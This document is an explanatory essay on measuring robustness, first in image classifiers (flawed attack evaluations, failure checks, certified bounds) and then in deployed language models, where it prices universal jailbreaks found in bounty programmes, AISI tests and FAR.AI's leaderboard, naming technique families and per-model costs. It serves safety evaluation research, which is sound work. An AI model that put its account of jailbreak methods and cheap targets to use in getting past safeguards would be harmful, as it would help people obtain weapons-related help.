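One of the two, by Sarkar and colleagues, scored 0.04. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack, so the model it targeted kept changing. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to about 1%.

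The other, by Yang and colleagues, adds a detector that rejects suspicious images. Such defences need two tests. In the regular test, the planted example is one that the detector lets through. But a detector tuned for the original task may rarely react to the altered one, in which case an attack that ignores the detector would pass. In the inverted test, the attack must therefore find an example that the detector flags. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

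Failing the test discredits the evaluation but does not show that the defence is weak, and any successful attack remains valid. Four of the improved attacks that broke defences still scored below 0.95, which suggests that a better attack could lower the upper bound further. The drop can be large, as with the defence by Mustafa and colleagues, where the original attack left 32.32% accuracy, a stronger one left 8.16%, and a third left 0.71%. As the testers moved the decision boundary closer to the planted example, the first two attacks succeeded less often, while the third still found the example every time.

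A pass is only a necessary condition for a sound evaluation. Two flawed evaluations passed:

- In one, the attack aimed away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test cannot detect this error because the altered classifier labels every unaltered image correctly.
- In the other, random changes succeeded on more than 75% of the images, even after the testers had drawn 9,999 inner copies instead of 999. The test was too easy to distinguish a good attack from a bad one.

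Of the 13 flawed evaluations, 2 passed, compared with 9 of the 13 improved attacks. A pass should therefore raise confidence in an attack, but 13 defences are too few to say by how much. A pass also does not establish a lower bound, because the natural adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted one.

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random changes succeed about as often at that difficulty, passing the test is not evidence that the attack is strong.

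### Symptoms of a failing attack

A planted example reveals that an attack is weak but not why. Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for evaluations in 2019, yet testers later found the same kinds of errors in thirteen newer defences. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, therefore turned the common errors into six automatic checks, each with a repair:

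| Symptom | How to measure it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | When computing gradients, treat the faulty component as if it left its input unchanged |
| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more among 100 nearly identical images | Average the loss over many random changes |
| Discarded success | An earlier step found an adversarial example, but the attack returned its last step | Return the best step |
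| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps still contributed at least 1% of the total range of the loss | Take more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Failure without a budget | The attack fails even if it may change the image without limit | Choose a different loss |

The last check resembles a planted example but requires no change to the model. An attacker who can change the photograph without limit could replace it with one from another class, so an adversarial example certainly exists.

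Some of these errors are simple. The versions of projected gradient descent in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the input from the last step, whether or not it was adversarial. In the original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All, the attack found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images. Keeping these examples would have lowered the measured accuracy from 67% to about 44%.

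Pintor and colleagues used the checks to repair the evaluations of seven defences, with 100 images each. Accuracy had been between 32% and 85% for six of them and 95% for the seventh, and it fell to 9% or less for all seven. No check flagged an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy. The defence left at 9% was k-Winners-Take-All, and two of the checks still flagged its evaluation after the repair. Those flags were correct, because Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of a version of that defence to 0.16%.

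The checks also flagged the evaluations of six robust models, most of them from RobustBench. On five of these models, the attack failed without a budget on 2 to 5 of the 10 images, and on the sixth it failed on all 10. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the evaluations are unreliable. This weakens the evidence for those models' scores, but an attack that gets stuck far from an image does not prove that an adversarial example lies close to it. Ten images per model is also a small sample, and AutoAttack combines the attacks used here with others.

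If no check is triggered, the evaluation is free of six known errors. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can find bugs but cannot show that none remain.

### Measuring attacks against the best one known

An attack can pass all these checks and still find changes much larger than necessary. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, measured this by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, with the same allowance of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. For each image, they kept the smallest successful change that any attack had found. These changes define a combined attack, against which they score the others:

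optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attack causes every image to be misclassified. A is the area under the scored attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget, from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the combined attack.

Suppose a classifier gets three images right, and the combined attack breaks them at distances of 1, 2 and 3. Then ε₀ is 3 and A* is the average distance, 2. Another attack breaks them at 1.5, 2 and 6. The curve stops at 3, so the 6 counts as 3 and A is 2.17. The score is (3 − 2.17)/(3 − 2), or 83%.

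The combined attack scores 100% by definition. If the true minimum distances were 0.5, 1 and 1.5, its score measured against them would be 33%, but the benchmark would not show this. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes the combined attack's result as the best-known lower bound on robustness. It is an upper bound on attack cost, because every distance comes from an attack that worked.

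Even with this limitation, the benchmark shows large differences between attacks. No single attack scored 100%, so combining attacks always helped. The best ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 reached 97.6%, while two versions of DeepFool scored 41% and 32% in ℓ2. Programs that share a name can perform very differently. For ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10, one library's version of the APGD attack scored 90.9% and another's 26%. The weaker version restarts its search five times by default, which ups its allowance before it can try smaller limits on the change. It still fooled the models on 98.8% of images when the size of the change did not matter, so a test that ignored size would hardly have revealed the weakness.

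Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, compared even more attacks by breaking known ones into parts and recombining them. They used four loss functions, three ways of ranking the input's features, three norms, four optimisers, and two on-off options, such as whether to begin from a random point. This gave 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They plotted accuracy against budget for each attack and used the lowest accuracy at each budget to define the Pareto Ensemble Attack.

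This envelope is weaker than AttackBench's combination because at each budget it uses one attack for the whole data set instead of the best attack for each image.

No single attack matched the envelope at every budget. Sheatsley and colleagues compared the budgets that attacks needed to push a digit classifier's accuracy below 1%. The best new attack needed 8% less than the best known one in ℓ∞, 41% less in ℓ0 (the number of changed pixels) and 50% less in ℓ2. The ℓ2 figure makes the known attacks look worse than they were, because DeepFool and a similar attack broke most digits with tiny changes but counted as needing an infinite budget, since they never got accuracy below 1%.

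Sheatsley and colleagues state that their measure is relative to the attacks they considered, not to provably worst-case examples. Nearly all the attacks in both studies follow gradients, so a defence that makes gradients misleading could defeat all of them, and the best attack would still score close to 100% on this measure.

### Attacks that exceed their budget

Upper bounds need to be checked, though checking them is easy. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that combines predictions from several image resolutions and network layers. Zhang and colleagues then published an adaptive attack on it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. According to Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, a programming error let the changes to the image reach 160/255, 20 times the budget.

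An attack of that size doesn't measure robustness at 8/255. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell identical images apart. Fort reports that the defence keeps some robustness when the attack stays within its budget. He co-designed the defence, so an independent rerun would be stronger evidence. The violation is easy to verify by subtracting the original image from the altered one and finding the largest difference.

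Fort also reports that attacks within the budget often produce images that people, too, would see as the new class. The classifier's new label may then not be a mistake. Checking an attack therefore requires looking at what the altered image shows as well as measuring the size of the change.

### A certificate and an attack on the same images

When the attack and the certificate cover the same model, images and norm, a tester can compute a gap ratio for each image. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, did this for a network that predicts a handwritten digit's rotation in degrees. They used randomized smoothing, which averages the network's predictions over many noisy copies of the image. An attack succeeds if it moves this average by more than 10 degrees.

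Their certificate uses the variance C of the noisy predictions and the steepness G of the smoothed prediction at the image. In its basic form, an ℓ2 change of size r can move the prediction by at most

Δ(r) = G·r + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The certified radius is the largest r for which Δ(r) is no more than 10 degrees. For a linear predictor, C equals σ²G², so the second term vanishes and the certificate is exact. If G is 20 degrees per unit and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 10/20 = 0.5, which is the true cost. A certificate that uses only the variance gives σ√ln(1 + 10²/C), or 0.42. The version in the experiment also uses the average prediction and the range of possible angles.

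The attack is projected gradient descent with a binary search over the budget from 0 to 5. A change of size 5 can turn 25 pixels from black to white. For 82 of the 100 test images, the results at σ = 0.5 were:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean certified radius | 0.146 |
| Mean attack radius | 0.504 |
| Mean gap ratio | 3.41 |
| Median gap ratio | 3.48 |

Two images had ratios of 0.39 and 0.65. A ratio below 1 is impossible if both bounds are valid, because it means an attack succeeded inside the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute these cases to sampling error, because the certificate depends on estimates of C and G that are allowed to fail 5% of the time. The attack may also contribute, since it estimates the smoothed prediction from samples. It also averages angles around the circle, while the certificate treats them as ordinary numbers, so the two may use slightly different predictions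 close to 180 degrees.

Comparing certificates on the same model partly shows which bound is loose, which the ratio of 3.41 does not. The mean certified radius over all 100 images is 0.059 without the gradient and 0.156 with it, so the weaker certificate was too low by a factor of at least about 2.6, apart from sampling error. It is unknown how loose the better certificate still is.

### Searches that hit their limit

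For the other 18 images, the search found no successful attack up to its limit of 5, and Zhang and Frank left them out of the ratios. These measurements are censored, and leaving them out can understate the gap because the images with the largest ratios are the most likely to reach the limit.

In their published averages, the mean certified radius is 0.156 for all 100 images and 0.146 for the 82, so it must be about 0.20 for the other 18. If the attack radius is at least 5 for each of those 18, their gap ratios average at least 5/0.20, or about 25. The mean gap ratio over all 100 images is then at least (82 × 3.41 + 18 × 25)/100, or about 7, which is twice the published figure.

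The median is much less sensitive, as long as fewer than half the images are censored, because we can find it without knowing their exact values. If we place the 18 censored images at the top of the ranking, the median moves from the middle of the 82 known ratios to about their 61st percentile. Most of the known ratios are between 2 and 5, so the new median is probably below 5. In attack studies, the median distance is also the budget at which half the attacks succeed, as Cinà and colleagues point out.

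A survival estimate is useful when searches stop at different points, so that some censored values fall among the known ones. Medical researchers use the Kaplan–Meier method for patients who leave a study early. Suppose five images have gap ratios of 2, more than 2.5, 3, 4, and more than 10. The calculation follows the share of images whose ratio is still higher:

1. At 2, one of five images drops out, which leaves 4/5, or 80%.
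2. At 2.5, a search stops. Its image no longer counts among those under observation, but the share stays at 80%.
3. At 3, one of the three remaining images drops out. The share falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%.
4. At 4, one of two drops out, and the share falls to 27%.

The share first falls below half at 4, so the estimated median is 4. Leaving out the two censored images would have given 3. The method assumes that images whose searches stopped early are otherwise like those that remain, which is false if testers give up sooner on images that are harder to attack.

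No statistical method can correct for a weak attack, and this one may have been weak on the 18 images. On the others, it needed an average change of only 0.504. Its binary search begins at 2.5, and if the attack fails there, the search tries only larger budgets. A single failure at 2.5 can therefore make it miss a successful change of 0.5. A search that misses small successful changes reports a radius that is too large, whereas Zhang and Frank write that an imperfect search may underestimate the true radius. Starting just above the certified radius and increasing the budget in small steps would show whether the 18 images are as robust as they appear.

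### Deciding which side to improve

A tester who faces a wide gap can combine these methods, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Increase the attack's effort until the result stops improving.** Use more steps, more restarts and different attacks, and keep the smallest successful change for each image after checking its size. If the curve is still falling, the attack is at least part of the problem. A flat curve is not enough to clear it, because an attack that has no usable gradient also stops improving.
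2. **Plant an adversarial example.** If the attack misses it, use the failure checks to find the cause, repair the attack and return to the first step. If the attack finds it and random changes do not, the certificate becomes the more likely source of the gap.
3. **Compute the exact cost on a small model** with the same design and training. This splits the gap ratio into the attack's share and the proof's share, as it did for Weng and colleagues' small digit networks. The split may change with size, so it is only a guide to the large model.
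4. **Tighten the certificate on the original model** by branching, adding joint constraints or measuring further facts such as the gradient. Any increase in the certified radius was looseness in the old proof. If the radius barely moves, the new method may share the old one's weakness, so the tester still cannot assign the rest of the gap to the attack.

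## Hours and dollars: tests of deployed language models

Nobody can compute the exact cost of attacking a commercial chatbot, and no theorem gives a useful minimum for the number of queries an attack needs. Testers therefore recruit human attackers or run automated ones, and report the search cost as the hours or dollars spent.

In most of these tests, testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* why developers worry about universal jailbreaks in particular. Building a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise can't check the answers, so they would need a method that reliably gets fully detailed answers to nearly every question.

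### What a price can mean

Suppose 100 people attack a model. One succeeds after 10 hours, and the other 99 give up after 20 hours each. The 10 hours are an upper bound on the time needed by an attacker with the successful person's skill and luck. The whole group spent 1,990 hours on one jailbreak, which is a better estimate of the hours somebody would have to pay for if they hired from the same group without knowing who would succeed.

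None of these figures is a lower bound for all attackers. If everyone had failed, the 2,000 hours would be a censored measurement, showing only that this group needed more time than that, and someone outside the group might still have succeeded in an afternoon.

### Human testing of Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses with a chatbot. A language model writes training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the "constitution"), and Anthropic trains the filters on these examples. One filter reads the user's prompt, and another reads the chatbot's answer as it is written and can stop it midway.

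In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to a bounty programme with rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 took an active part over two months. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and when the researchers required about as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, nobody got more than six answers.

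The estimated effort, based on usage logs, was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the paper reports "over 3,000" hours. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, which made it harder to attack than a system a company could sell.

One submission seemed to succeed, but it relied on a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, which is reasonable in a test of the classifiers. But an attacker can exploit any part of a deployed system, so such errors lower the cost of attacking it.

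In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

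Testers found no universal jailbreak in the bounty programme and one in the public demo, but the two systems could still be equally strong. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in a 4,720-hour test about 28% of the time.

Anthropic points out two ways in which the demo was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in practice it could repair weaknesses and watch for users who set off the filters repeatedly.

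Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, objected to the bounty programme's success criterion. He argued that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, partly meet this objection by also counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They compared four systems:

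| System | Queries by testers | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version, with bounties of up to $35,000, and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this version the most robust of the four because it had the fewest high-risk attacks per query, but a single attack is weak evidence. A system exactly as vulnerable as the oldest one would average 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, and would have one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues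 also changed the rewards and half of the questions for the last two systems.

The third system shows how much the result depends on the attacker. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for it, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that bypassed classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing.

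### Hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI also tests models for their developers. Its researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version.

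The successor, GPT-5.6, fared similarly before its launch in July 2026. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's account. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These times are upper bounds on how long the search takes a government team experienced in such attacks. At an assumed $300 an hour, six hours of one expert's time would cost $1,800. That figure leaves out the years it took to acquire the skill, the price of the queries, and any help the developer gave the testers.

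OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost over $1 million. Because this was a defender's search for many weaknesses, we can't infer from it what an attacker would pay to find the first one. OpenAI thinks any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

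### The AI Security Leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to price jailbreaks of several companies' models in dollars. They work with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Their toolkit contains 67 techniques, such as role-play, fake documents to complete, text encodings and fixed follow-up messages. A candidate jailbreak combines several of these techniques, and more than 100 million combinations are possible.

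They drew 1,000 candidates at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. All 1,500 went through three stages:

1. Try the candidate on eight harmful requests in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). It advances in a domain if it succeeds on at least four.
2. Try it on 24 new requests in that domain. It advances if it succeeds on at least half.
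3. Try it on the domain's full set of 72 requests. It counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 75%.

A jailbreak that is universal in several domains counts once in the following totals:

| Model | Random candidates that were universal | Expert candidates that were universal | Average spent per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | $58 |
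| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

The $58 and $278 averages are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok and about $5,000 on the one against Gemini. Both averages are good evidence for an upper bound because FAR.AI found jailbreaks at that price, but they exclude the cost of the toolkit, the collection of harmful requests and the salaries of the people who built them. Timm and colleagues say that for an attacker without such tools, the figures show only which models are harder to jailbreak, not what a jailbreak would cost.

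### From attempts to dollars

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, not 63, but may have to pay to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the average amount an attacker would spend to confirm a first universal jailbreak in a given domain. The attacker draws candidates from the pool in random order, tries each on eight requests, and discards it if it succeeds on fewer than four. Each candidate that passes gets more attempts, for a total of 103, and the attacker stops once a candidate succeeds on at least 75% of them.

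The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size formula. With that many attempts, a candidate whose true success rate is 75% is accepted about 5% of the time under the usual test, while a candidate at 85% passes about 80% of the time. The estimated cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R,

where:

- c is the average price of one attempt.
- s is the average chance that a candidate passes the eight-request screen.
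- V is the number of candidates tested, and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the confirmation.
- R corrects for near-duplicates, which it detects by counting shared techniques. Ten copies of one jailbreak are really a single weakness, so they would multiply the estimate by ten.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of 1,000 candidates pass the screen, W is 20 and R is 1.5. Each candidate takes 17.5 attempts on average, or $1.75. The attacker goes through 1,000/20 = 50 candidates, or 75 after multiplying by R, so the cost is about $131. An attacker who skips the screen and gives every candidate 103 attempts would pay about $770.

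The published estimates show a similar saving wherever the search found a universal jailbreak:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
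| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are listed at more than $14,200 in all five domains, with and without the screen. Timm and colleagues found that varying the formula's settings changed the dollar amounts but not the ranking of the models.

### What "more than $14.2k" means

If no candidate succeeds, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then replace W with 3, using the statistical rule of three. If a share p of the pool is universal, the chance of drawing n candidates and finding no universal one is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of the pool, or one candidate in 334, would pass the test.

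Many jailbreaks could still exist. If the draws represented all 100 million combinations equally, 0.3% would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

An attacker who draws from a pool with one success per 334 candidates needs 334 draws on average. At $42.50 per candidate, the price that the published figure implies, this costs $14,200. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much if a jailbreak exists. But the rule of three bounds the average, and many attackers would get lucky earlier. At a success rate of 0.3%, the chances are as follows:

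| Attacker spends | Chance of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| $730 | 5% |
| $1,500 | 10% |
| $9,800 | 50% |
| $14,200 | 63% |
| $42,500 | 95% |

These are upper limits on the chances of an attacker who draws from the same pool at the same price, because 0.3% is the highest rate compatible with the test at 95% confidence. If the pool contains no universal jailbreak, the chances are zero. For a defender who wants to keep such an attacker's chance of success below 5%, the relevant figure is therefore $730, not $14,200.

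### One cap for two attackers

The $14,200 figure may also be miscalculated. It is the same for the attacker who screens candidates with eight attempts and the one who always uses 103, although screening cuts the cost by a factor of 5 to 11 in the other rows of the table. The saving should be even larger for a model that resists nearly everything, because almost every candidate drops out after eight attempts. If $14,200 is the right cost without screening, the formula gives a cost with screening of about 8/103 of that, or $1,100.

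Timm and colleagues do not explain why the two figures agree, but their tests of the settings point to a possible reason. When they varied the length of the screen from 1 to 30 attempts, the cap stayed between $13,900 and $14,200. If few candidates passed, the cap would have grown almost in proportion to the screen's length. The calculation therefore seems to have assumed that nearly every candidate passes the screen and goes on to the full 103 attempts. That assumption makes the attack look more expensive, which is the wrong direction of error for a figure meant as a minimum.

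The cap is also the same for all four models, although the formula uses each model's own price per attempt. FAR.AI spent at most 9 cents per attempt on the random search against Grok, since each of the 1,000 candidates got at least 40 attempts. A cap of $14,200 implies about 41 cents per attempt, unless the correction for duplicates accounts for the difference. At 9 cents, the cap for Grok in the biological domain would be about $3,100 without the screen and $240 with it. Without the underlying data, an outsider can't tell which step produced the same cap for all four models. The count of zero successes in 1,000 draws is more reliable than the cap because it doesn't depend on these calculations.

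### Successes that the graders missed

That count depends on the grading. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored every answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content. When Timm and colleagues checked it against human judgments of 600 answers, they found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks.

Missed successes matter more here than in an ordinary survey because a candidate jailbreak must reach 75%. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that truly worked on 75% of requests would score about 57%, and a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The graders missed a third of the successes on biological requests, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and fail.

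The graders' misses cannot have been quite so even, because ten expert candidates counted as universal in the biological domain against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, biology is the only domain where the random search found nothing against any of the four models, and it is also where the graders missed the most. The miss rate for the more robust models is unknown, because the human check covered 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and after a second review none of them was a successful jailbreak.

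Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have found more jailbreaks than they counted. They argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models, which is plausible given the size of the differences. But it does affect any claimed minimum cost, since every missed jailbreak makes the true cost lower than the estimate. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. A jailbreak that impairs the model's reasoning may be of little use to an attacker. In a test by Cunningham and colleagues, two attacks on older filters reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

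### Attackers who do not draw at random

Few real attackers would combine techniques at random. When an expert chose the combinations, the share that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. Someone drawing from the expert's combinations would need about 1.3 tries instead of 16 for Grok, and about 2 instead of 56 for Gemini. The expert used the same 67 techniques and did not tailor the combinations to any one model, so the gain came from knowing which combinations tend to work.

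The expert's 500 candidates also failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably better evidence of robustness than the 1,000 random failures, because these candidates were far more effective elsewhere, but it is harder to convert into a cost. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate, but it assumes random draws, and one person's choices are not a random sample of what experts would try.

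Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that use the target's responses to improve the next prompt. They say these attacks can work especially well on the most robust models, where fixed prompts stop making progress. But they also say that running them on so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. Excluding these attacks can determine whether a test finds one that works. In Nasr and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive search often succeeded, while the fixed template never did.

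The results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in the same way. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model, but AISI had found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours and several for GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI blocked the attacks that AISI reported, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards a few weeks later. The two results would be compatible even if the safeguards had not changed, because skilled people who adapt to the model's answers can try attacks outside FAR.AI's pool.

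The same limit applies to human testing. Testers in the bounty programme spent 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, so the rule of three suggests that similar testers would find at most one per 580 hours. The rule assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a jailbreak, although people learn as they go and differ greatly in skill. The estimate also gives no information about attackers who did not take part.

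Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker refused by one model may simply switch to another. The relevant price for help with chemical weapons would then be Grok's $102, however well the other models resist attack.

### How to word a cost claim

"A jailbreak costs at least $14,000" leaves out what the figure depends on. A usable claim names four things:

- The attacker class, including which techniques the attacker may use, whether the attack may adapt to the model's answers, and what tools and skills the attacker already has.
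- The budget, meaning how much the testers actually tried and spent. If they found nothing, the claim should give the number of tries and say whether the dollar figure is an average, a minimum or the price of a given chance of success.
- The success criterion. With no jailbreak at all, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an answer that the graders counted as harmful to one of 36 detailed cyber requests in at least one of ten tries. That may have been a grading error, but an attacker with a single question faces a much easier task than one who needs a universal jailbreak.
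- The date and the version of the model. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the expert's universal jailbreaks for biological requests went from ten to zero, while the other domains stayed about as weak or got weaker.

FAR.AI's random search supports the following claim about Claude Fable 5: "In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of 67 jailbreak techniques, none of which adapted to the model's answers. Its automated graders found no combination that worked on 75% of the harmful requests in any of five domains. At 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of such combinations would have passed this test." This bound implies that, at $42.50 per combination, an attacker limited to this method would spend at least $14,200 on average to find a combination that passes, and would have at most a 5% chance of finding one after spending $730.

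A claim based on a successful attack needs the same details but is easier to word: "In 2026, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for testing GPT-5.5." Six hours is then an upper bound for that team and that version of the safeguards. Another team might need less time, and the same team might need more after OpenAI's later updates.
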